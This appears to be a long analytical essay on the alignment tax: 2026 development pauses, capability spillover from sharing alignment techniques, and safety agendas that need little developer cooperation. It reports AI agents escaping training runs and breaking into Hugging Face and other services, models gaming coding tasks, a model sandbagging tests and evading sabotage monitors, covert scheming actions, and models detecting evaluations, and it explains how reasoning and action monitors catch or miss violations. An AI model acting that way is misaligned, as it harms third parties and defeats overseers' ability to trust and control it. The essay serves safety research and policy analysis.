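The index mostly grades what companies have written down and disclosed, so a developer that does careful work without disclosing it will score badly, while one that publishes an impressive framework will score well before it has had to give up anything to follow it. Publishing a policy might take a few employees several weeks, while Anthropic's delay took more than a hundred people off other work. Still, outsiders have little reason to assume that a company with a low grade would give up more if safety became expensive. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is a small exception.

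The grades also predate all of the 2026 pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best grades, announced the largest delays, which suggests that the index has some validity. But their agents had also caused some of the most serious known incidents, and their rivals may have had incidents that nobody reported. The public did not learn of Gemini's break-ins for four months, even though its developer had the third-best grade.

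### How much the delays prove

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists three explanations unrelated to safety that sceptics were offering in August. The companies might be trying to shut out competitors, cutting spending before going public, or short of computing power. He also allows that they may dislike what they are seeing in their newest models.

The explanation about spending doesn't fit Anthropic's November delay well, since the company had already sold its shares. A shortage of chips would justify postponing a training run, but it wouldn't explain why Anthropic moved engineers from its training teams to alignment. The suspicion about shutting out competitors is harder to dismiss, because Amodei announced the delay in the same essay in which he asked Congress for rules. A reputation for restraint can help a company lobby, even if the restraint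 is sincere.

Most of the pauses also followed incidents that had harmed someone else. After its agents attacked Hugging Face and four other services, OpenAI had strong reasons to secure its systems, including lawsuits, investigations and the chance of a repeat, whatever it thought about long-term risk. An ordinary software company might also suspend a product that kept breaking into other companies. The pauses are good evidence that developers will make sacrifices to stop harm they can see, but weaker evidence that they will do so to find a hidden goal in a model that has behaved well so far.

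But an incident is also evidence that a risk is real, and a sensible developer responds by becoming more careful. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of test results, and Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. Both companies held back while Google was releasing a new model about every two weeks. That is more restraint than Leike's 2023 argument about competition would suggest, and more than most race models predict for closely matched rivals that each care only about winning.

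The delays were short, though. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, and Anthropic's delay lasted six weeks. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment. OpenAI's pauses amount to about 7% of one year, and Anthropic's delay to about 12%. A company that can accept a six-week delay may be unable to accept one of two years.

Each company also decided for itself when it had done enough. No rule required OpenAI to wait for METR or Redwood to check its repairs. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's summary, some insiders wanted new training to stop, and some feared that their leaders would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold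 back even when it costs us", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News. By then the company will have had six weeks to see how its customers, shareholders and rivals react. Extending the delay while Google and OpenAI go on training would be much harder than starting it, and nothing except Anthropic's own judgement would oblige it to do so.

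## Sharing alignment techniques with rivals and the risk of capability spillover

If the engineers Anthropic has moved to alignment find a better technique before January, the company will have to decide whether to share it with Google and OpenAI. Publishing it would let them make their systems safer too, and a rival's system could cause a catastrophe even if Anthropic's are safe. But many alignment techniques also make AI systems more useful, so publishing one might help every developer reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Researchers call this side effect capability spillover or a capability externality.

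An alignment technique might achieve little if its developer keeps it private. Suppose five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 18.5%. One of them finds a technique that cuts its risk to 3%. If it keeps the technique to itself, the total falls only to 17.6%. If all five use it, the total falls to 14.1%, so about four fifths of the possible benefit comes from the other developers using it.

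### Training on human feedback

RLHF is the best case to study because safety researchers helped develop it and every leading company now uses it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the RLHF work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

Before 2017, most researchers Christiano talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. OpenAI's first project of this kind showed that it could work, and by 2019 a team there had done it with language models. Christiano sees this as groundwork for alignment. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a person judge their answers, need the same methods. Building the simple version also lets researchers study how it fails, for example when a model learns to mislead the people who rate it, rather than only argue about whether that would happen.

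OpenAI also used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. In the comments under Christiano's post, one critic argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success because he thought it was the only substantial difference from GPT-3.

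Christiano disagreed. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because ordinary people could easily talk to it, and because few of them had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and he expected companies to adopt human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

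They also disagreed about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies. The critic believed, based on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If so, he thought, it showed that the next best method produces a chatbot nobody could sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft may simply have trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without human feedback did not.

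The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was a 2–5% increase. Christiano accepted that and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks. He worried at least as much about the new competitors, since he expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the companies already in the lead.

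A different commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on human feedback achieved nothing if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if nobody else would have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that people have to weigh a harmful effect against the good ones. This is a fair answer, but the point about timing applies to the harm as well. If starting early gave alignment researchers extra years to study the technique, it also gave companies extra time to build products with it.

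Christiano also argued that if safety researchers had held back human feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they realised their mistake. He thinks most useful safety work will happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he would rather AI approach that point gradually than suddenly. One commenter doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment easier, because reckless developers can use better AI too.

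### Whether to do the research, and whether to publish it

In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that safety researchers should avoid advancing general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and efficient learning. One of their reasons is that they want many more people to work on safety, and a large field that regularly made AI more capable would do much more damage than a few researchers who did so occasionally.

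Hendrycks and Woodside want researchers to measure the spillover instead of relying on intuition. Their example is anomaly detection, an image classifier's ability to notice that a picture is unlike anything it was trained on. Classifiers that are better at ordinary recognition tend to be better at this too, so a researcher can raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. If a new method raises the anomaly score by 5 points but also improves ordinary accuracy by an amount that usually adds 2 points to that score, only the other 3 points count as progress on safety. They add that improving ordinary accuracy wouldn't be enough anyway. If the trend held, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88% on anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50%.

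Human feedback does badly on this test because people generally prefer the answers of smarter models, so training a model to produce preferred answers also makes it more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside would rather teach models ethical values, which contain less information about how to do tasks well. They draw a similar distinction within truthfulness, where teaching a model to report its beliefs honestly and with the right degree of confidence makes it safer, but teaching it to have accurate beliefs makes it more capable.

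The main objection to their rule is that it would have ruled out human feedback and, if Christiano's estimates are right, gained the world only days or weeks. Christiano compares keeping AI unhelpful in order to slow it down with opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because researchers often don't know what a discovery will be good for until long after they have made it.

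Hendrycks and Woodside admit that any work that makes AI safer also makes companies a little more willing to deploy it, but they don't think this is a reason to limit safety research to a select few. MIRI was stricter. In 2018 it decided to keep its new research private by default because it worried that insights deep enough to help with alignment might also help people build AGI. This avoids spillover, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Qi and Wei could show that safeguards for open-weight models were less durable than they looked only because other researchers had published those safeguards.

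AE Studio goes furthest in the other direction. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes the best possible outcome as a technique that would eliminate the risk of extinction and improve capabilities so much that every developer would need it to compete. The spillover would then persuade rivals to adopt the technique. AE Studio doesn't claim that anyone has found one. It opposes continuing capabilities work in the meantime, and warns that companies may present ordinary capability gains as safety work.

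Most alignment researchers seem to reject a strict ban on research with capability spillover. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on AE Studio's survey of about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has some probability of also advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found.

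These figures are weaker evidence for open publication than they look. Almost any research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so it's easy to disagree with a ban on such research. The question was also about doing the research rather than publishing it, and someone who would do it might still keep a particular result private. According to a longer write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio found nearly all respondents by posting on two online forums, and most were under 30.

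More than 60% of the same researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio interprets this to mean that they think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research adds little to its speed, which would make the two answers consistent.

### A rule for deciding

A developer that wants to reduce the total risk can compare what sharing a technique would prevent with what it would cost in time. It should share if

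*a* × *r* > *t* × *w*,

where

- *a* is the chance that rivals adopt the technique,
- *r* is how much their adoption would reduce the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points,
- *t* is the number of weeks by which sharing brings dangerous AI closer,
- *w* is how many points of risk each lost week adds, because people have less time to prepare.

In the example with five developers, total risk falls by 3.5 points if the other four all adopt the technique. Suppose there is a 40% chance that all four adopt it and a 60% chance that none does. Suppose the developer loses four weeks by sharing, and each lost week adds 0.1 points of risk, or about 5 points a year. Sharing then prevents an expected 1.4 points of risk and adds 0.4, so the developer should share. The table shows the result of changing one number at a time.

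| Assumption | Risk prevented (points) | Risk added (points) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 40% × 3.5 = 1.4 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | Share |
| Rivals have a 10% chance of adopting it | 10% × 3.5 = 0.35 | 0.4 | Keep private, narrowly |
| Adoption reduces risk by 0.8 points | 40% × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.4 | Keep private, narrowly |
| Sharing costs 16 weeks | 1.4 | 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 | Keep private |
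| Each lost week adds 0.4 points | 1.4 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | Keep private |

With the other numbers fixed, the answer changes if sharing loses more than 14 weeks, if the chance of adoption is below about 11%, or if adoption reduces the risk by less than one point. Fourteen weeks is far above Christiano's estimate of ChatGPT's effect but within his critic's range. Both estimates are for the whole product, though, and the critic credited human feedback with at least half of the effect. At exactly half, his range for the technique would be four to eight weeks, and even he would favour sharing a technique that prevented this much risk. The value of a week is the least certain number. It is close to zero if developers would waste the extra time, and much higher if a pause or a treaty would follow soon.

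The rule also depends on what would happen without sharing. If rivals would find the technique themselves within a few months, sharing it prevents less risk and loses less time. They are most likely to find profitable techniques, because they are already looking for them. They probably won't look for a technique that improves safety but not the product, so sharing it could prevent a risk that nothing else would, while losing very little time. But *a* may be close to zero, because rivals would have no commercial reason to use such a technique.

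The formula treats all lost time alike, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) separates two ways in which capabilities can spill over. Joint research may push the frontier forward for everyone, or it may help a rival catch up. Catching up matters if the leader plans to use its lead for safety. Suppose a careful company is four months ahead and sharing a technique brings its rival one month closer. If safety work slows the company by 20%, its lead lasts 15 months instead of 20.

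A company can't take back a paper after publishing it, so when the estimates are this rough, it has a reason to wait or to share the technique with a few developers first. That reason is weak if a rival is about to train a system that needs the technique.

### What developers have shared so far

Published papers have probably spread more alignment techniques than anything else. OpenAI described how it trained InstructGPT, so any developer with enough money could copy the method. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes, reported that alignment training made large models more capable but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable. Competitors could learn from the paper how to do the training and could expect it to improve their own large models.

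Governments have also published tools for testing models. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect and a foundation in Singapore released Project Moonshot, both software frameworks for evaluations. According to Bucknall and colleagues, an international network of government safety institutes used the two tools in a joint trial. Tools like these spread little capability, because they measure a model without improving it.

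OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own alignment tests on models the other had released, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved as well as them or better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. These refusals avoided false answers but also left out many correct ones.

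The companies exchanged test results but not training methods, so they gave away very little about how to build a better model. But test results only show a company what to fix, so it still doesn't get any better way its rival has of fixing it.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is a more permanent channel. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This helps against criminals who try the same trick on several companies, but it does less about misalignment. The members at the time were also all American companies.

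American and Chinese researchers exchange ideas mainly through universities. Bucknall and colleagues report that they write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In 2017, China overtook the UK as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Exchange on AI in general has advanced capabilities. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers everywhere adopted the design.

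Bucknall and colleagues judged four kinds of safety research by how much risk rival countries would run if they worked on them together.

| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware and security, or one side hides a back door in the system |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries shape the rules to suit themselves |
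| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing power for research | A rival uses it to build more capable systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons | The tests reveal sensitive security information |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, without ruling out the other two. Neither would align a rival's model. Verification shows whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and a protocol records what both sides already know. Human feedback does change how a model behaves, but they cite it as a technique that improves performance along with safety. The safest things to share with a rival therefore do more to support an agreement to pay the alignment tax than to reduce the tax.

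RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation with China and focusing on risk management procedures and incident reporting.

### Nuclear locks

The United States has shared safety technology with a dangerous rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too, so helping the Soviet Union secure its weapons was in America's interest.

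The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied when the United States shared technology of this kind with rivals and when it held back. He argues that complexity matters. Officials can explain a simple idea in conversation, but engineers have to work together to pass on the practical knowledge behind a complex safety system, which requires trust and may expose secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

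China's experience shows how much exchanging complex knowledge depends on politics. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China started late and was eager to learn when scientific cooperation began in the 1970s. The two countries later opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. RAND thinks contacts like these matter, because the experts who helped make it possible to share locks already had a history of talking to each other.

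The comparison with AI holds best for motive. If a badly aligned Chinese system could harm Americans, American developers have a reason to make it safer, as their government did with Soviet weapons. The comparison holds much less well for spillover, because human feedback makes a model better at most of what its users want, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. A lock could have encouraged the Soviet Union to deploy more weapons in riskier places, but that effect is indirect. Race models predict a similar indirect effect in AI, with developers using safety gains to move faster.

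Alignment also looks more like Ding's complex technologies than a simple lock. Engineers can test whether a lock stops an unauthorised user, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model has a hidden goal. In the 1960s, one government could pass a lock design to another that owned every weapon that needed it, whereas an American company that wants to make Chinese AI safer has to persuade several competing companies, some of which publish their models for anyone to modify.

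Some safety ideas are simple enough to share as easily as the lock designs. A company could tell its rivals that agents in an offline training run may find a way onto the internet, as OpenAI's did in September, and explain how monitors caught them. Its rivals could then look for the same problem without learning anything about how to train a better model.

### Why a rival may not use what it receives

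A small developer may lack the staff to use a published technique. Anthropic published how its classifiers work, but a company with a few dozen engineers would have to move many of those engineers off its next model to build something comparable. Sharing finished code and training data would reduce that work, though the company would still have to adapt the classifiers to its own model and test them.

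The rival may also distrust a technique it is offered. A Chinese developer could suspect that an American safety technique was designed to slow it down, or that the code contained a hidden weakness. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries building verification tools together should work openly and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. The same approach would help with shared alignment tools, but it won't reassure a developer that doubts the technique is worth the trouble.

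The biggest obstacle to rivals using shared alignment techniques is probably a lack of motive. Z.ai did little to restrict GLM-5.2, although developers had known for years how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Another paper on refusal training would hardly have changed that. By contrast, every leading developer adopted training on human feedback, because customers noticed the improvement.

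A rival can also adopt only the part of a technique that improves capability. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a method in which an AI agent thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A careful developer could have the agent check whether the action is ethical as well as whether it will work and what it will cost. The ethical check takes a little longer, so a developer in a hurry could leave it out and still get a better agent. That developer would add to the time lost, *t*, without adding to the reduction in risk, *r*.

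## Research agendas that work when developers will not pay

A developer in a hurry keeps the parts of a safety method that improve its product and drops the rest. Researchers can prepare for this by checking how much of their plans such a developer would keep. The best-known plans come from companies that already spend something on safety, so researchers can easily miss how much those plans rely on the developer paying the alignment tax.

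### Google DeepMind's plan

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think such systems could plausibly exist by 2030, so they favour safeguards that a company can quickly add to its existing training process. They call this an "anytime" approach, which suits a developer that is short of time.

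The plan from Shah and colleagues doesn't help with an unwilling developer. They say that all frontier developers need to adopt the safeguards against misuse, because a criminal can switch to the least protected system. They also accept that restraint may not accomplish much if one careless developer races ahead. They regard both as governance problems, which the plan doesn't cover.

The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* rates this as the best plan from any frontier company, but lists eight conditions that it depends on:

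1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal a model's dangerous abilities if it has them.
5. Google can align the AI that does its alignment research, or easily spot that it is misaligned, or use it safely without aligning it.
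6. Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
7. An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment isn't itself an existential threat.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

If each of the eight conditions had an independent 90% chance of being true, all of them would hold only 43% of the time. That calculation is too harsh on the plan, because the conditions probably tend to hold or fail together, and Google's researchers see automated research as a way to speed up their work, not as their main aim. The plan also has a second line of defence, which uses security and monitoring to limit the damage if a model is misaligned. On the first condition, *On Google's safety plan* quotes a reply saying that the approach should handle bigger jumps than those between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that this could be wrong.

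Only the condition about Google's computing power depends directly on the company's willingness to pay, and no technical result can make it true. The essay's remedy is to combine measures that depend on different conditions. If three measures each have an independent 50% chance of working, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one does. For Google, this would mean building monitoring that its security team would run even if the company never reserved computing power for alignment research.

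### Who pays for alignment bootstrapping

Alignment bootstrapping depends on a company using its AI systems for alignment research just when they become most valuable for other work. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* argues that companies probably won't do this. They already employ many human researchers and assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. They will also still be able to use competition as an excuse, since the second-place company will be at most a few months behind.

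A company could answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when systems get close to being dangerous. The essay argues that a company that means this should show it by putting safety first now.

One commenter replied that the share of research effort devoted to alignment may not have to change. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them working on alignment, and AI systems then do the work of 9,000 more. If the company keeps the same split, its alignment effort grows from 50 researchers to 500 while its capabilities effort grows from 950 to 9,500. Alignment research could even speed up more than capabilities research, which a shortage of computing power may hold back more. But Anthropic has said it needs frontier models to do safety research. If so, alignment experiments will also need more and more computing power, and this advantage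 may disappear. The commenter agreed that a larger share would improve the odds.

Companies are close to having to make this choice. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The evidence on how companies will choose is mixed. OpenAI reportedly left its Superalignment team short of chips, while Anthropic recently moved more than a hundred technical staff to safety work.

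*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to bootstrapping even when a company funds it fully. It argues that a company relying on this strategy is admitting that alignment is too hard for its own staff, and is betting on a method nobody has ever used.

Researchers can still make the use of AI for alignment research depend less on how much AI labour a developer gives to it. They can prepare a list of alignment experiments that need little computing power and that a program can score, so that even a small share of AI labour achieves something. If a developer sells access to a model that can do research, a foundation or a government can also pay for that model to study alignment in open-weight systems. These outsiders would not have the developer's unreleased models, though, and someone would still have to persuade the developer to use the results.

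### What Anthropic's bumpers require

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a way to catch and fix misalignment without first solving the alignment problem. The company trains a model, audits it at several points with many different methods, and looks for the cause of any warning sign. It then rewinds the training and tries again until the warning signs stop. After release, it keeps monitoring the model. Using an early version of this process, Anthropic found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were gaming their coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

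Under the proposal, a company whose attempts keep failing in the same way should change plans and explain as well as it can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. The proposal acknowledges that aligning a model of expert human ability might be enormously slow and expensive, and that each new attempt might mean throwing away much of a costly training run. In that case, the approach works only if competitors and regulators leave developers as much time as they need. Companies rarely have that much time, so the proposal relies on a lead or an agreement when alignment looks hardest.

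Competition can also weaken the process earlier. Many warning signs will be ambiguous, and Anthropic says that how deeply to investigate them should depend partly on whether other developers are already taking much greater risks, which is a reason to investigate less in a close race.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a misaligned model will pass the audits. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model and the audits miss one such model in a hundred. The chance that at least one has passed is about 10% after 10 attempts and about 50% after 70. Anthropic thinks an excellent set of audits might stay reliable through thousands of attempts, but that a company with only two or three audits could be fooled after a handful. An indifferent developer is likely to have few audits and to keep trying until a model passes.

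The process would be safer with such a developer if it announced a maximum number of attempts before starting, and if an outside group ran one or two audits only at the end, so that the developer never adjusted its training to pass them. Both changes require little of the developer until an audit fails, and then it still has to be willing to stop.

### Monitoring written reasoning

OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of its case that its systems are safe, and much of that has relied on reading what models write before they act. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from competing companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a new and fragile opportunity. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented that difficulty as reassuring.

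Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) was less reassuring. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also found that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But good results like these are harder to trust because Astra is harder to monitor.

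The decline in monitorability seems to be part of a trend. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported that models that predict text better, and models with some newer designs, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

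Several groups inside a company have to cooperate for this safeguard to work. Designers have to choose a model that reasons in text, and trainers have to avoid rewarding it for reasoning that merely looks good. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the monitoring that follows at OpenAI. Small programs monitor the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and people respond to the alerts. When OpenAI replayed its agents' attack on Hugging Face through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

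A rival that declines to pay the alignment tax can save a lot of money. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes the looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same part of the network several times before writing anything. Studies found that it can match a standard model with 50–90% less computing power. If a rival halves its computing bill this way, a company that keeps the standard design pays twice as much for the same answer, a performance tax of 100%. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy through distillation. An indifferent developer therefore has two commercial reasons to make its models less readable.

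OpenAI uses loops in part of Astra and says it limited them to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies going further. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" (TNW, 2026).

A version for an indifferent developer would rely mainly on the model's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. Many companies already keep these records, which exist whatever the model's design. Monitoring only actions usually catches less, as OpenAI's research showed, but there are exceptions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to check GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of violations when given only the actions,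 and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain why or say how many records the test covered, so the gap may not generalise. One possibility is that plausible explanations in the reasoning led the monitor to dismiss violations.

A company can guard against this by running two separate monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that also sees the reasoning, and investigating whenever either raises an alert. In AISI's test, that pair would have missed at most 19% of violations. Running both would cost more and raise more false alarms than running one, so a developer reluctant to pay for both should start with the monitor that sees only actions.

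### Interpretability audits

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, so their work could reveal a goal that the model never writes down. Doing this thoroughly is expensive. One aim is to find a model's "features", the internal patterns that correspond to concepts. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment research* estimates that finding all of them would take much more computing power than training the model.

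Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the field was still too young to check for models that only pretend to be aligned. Anthropic was more hopeful. Its first major trial of alignment audits suggested that several independent methods can reveal facts that ordinary tests miss, at least in favourable conditions.

Audits for hidden goals need specialists with access to the model's weights, and a manager who will delay or retrain the model if the specialists find a problem. A rival that skips the audits avoids those delays. Auditing one company's model also doesn't show whether another company's model has a hidden goal.

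The option that requires the least from developers is a probe like the one in Anthropic's classifier system. OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring. Researchers should publish the examples and code needed to train a probe, so that an engineer can rebuild it for each new model. Another method in Anthropic's trial requires only sending text to the model. The auditor prompts the model to speak as someone other than its usual assistant character, which may lead it to reveal things the assistant wouldn't. Outsiders can try this on any product that accepts such prompts, and on open-weight models they can run the full audit without asking the developer.

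### Training data and written principles

A developer can also teach a model better behaviour through what it reads. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a test of this with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. The result also relies on trusting the models' written reasoning, which has since become harder to do.

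In this case the developer's training team has to act, but the work is a small burden compared with delaying a release. A rival that skips the work saves little, so competition discourages this method less than it discourages monitoring or audits.

One agenda might not need the developer's cooperation. A commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggested publishing many good stories and essays about AI systems that behave well, so that future models learn from them. The idea resembles the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining*, and it doesn't interfere with any other strategy. The commenter knew of only one attempt, a $5,000 grant for science fiction written by AI, and thought a significant effect was unlikely.

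Text written by volunteers may have little effect because it would be a tiny share of the training data. If volunteers published 100 million words and a developer trained on 10 trillion, their text would be 0.001% of the total, so the developer would have to give it extra weight for it to matter much. An indifferent developer might instead filter it out as low-quality. Someone could do more by offering companies a finished, tested collection of text that engineers can add to their own data. Using that collection would cost a developer little, as would removing dangerous text from the training data, though removal mainly protects against misuse.

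### External evaluation

Outsiders can already test any model that is on sale. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models with some safeguards relaxed. A similar test with ordinary customer access would cost the developer almost nothing, and the developer couldn't prevent it without refusing customers. Open-weight models are even easier to test. Of these research agendas, this one depends least on the developer's goodwill, as long as someone else pays the evaluators.

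It has two serious limits. Ordinary customers can't use a company's internal-only models, and leading companies now hide their models' full reasoning to prevent distillation. Even an official evaluator depends on the company. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. AISI also worries that models from the same family share blind spots.

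Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they might be under evaluation. In one test, they wrote this in 57–83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real coding sessions. An evaluator without access to data from real use could easily overrate such a model.

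An evaluation programme for indifferent developers would test released models continuously through ordinary accounts, using tasks that look like normal work. Checking internal models requires a law or an agreement, so researchers shouldn't assume they will have that access when they design the programme.

### Designing a method for a reluctant adopter

The differences between these versions suggest that a method should be easy to export as code or data. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's tests of monitorability, along with code for computing the score. The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Another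 company can run these tests without hiring anyone from OpenAI, although measuring a decline in monitorability doesn't reverse it.

A safety method for developers who will not pay should also work without skilled staff. A ready-made collection of training text does, because an engineer only has to add it to the training data. OpenAI's layered monitoring needs somebody to investigate the alerts, so researchers who want smaller companies to use something similar should build in a default response, such as suspending the agent until a person approves its next step.

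Outsiders should be able to check the result, particularly if the company isn't sincere. After OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training, it investigated and argued that this had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Redwood could reach that conclusion only because OpenAI had explained its evidence. Researchers can make such reviews easier by deciding in advance which records a company should keep.

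A method should also benefit whoever adopts it. Shah and colleagues suggest training AI systems to check with the user before any important and irreversible action. Customers will readily see why an agent should ask before deleting a database, and the same check gives a person the chance to stop a misaligned agent. Constant requests would annoy customers, so they have to be limited to actions that can't be undone.

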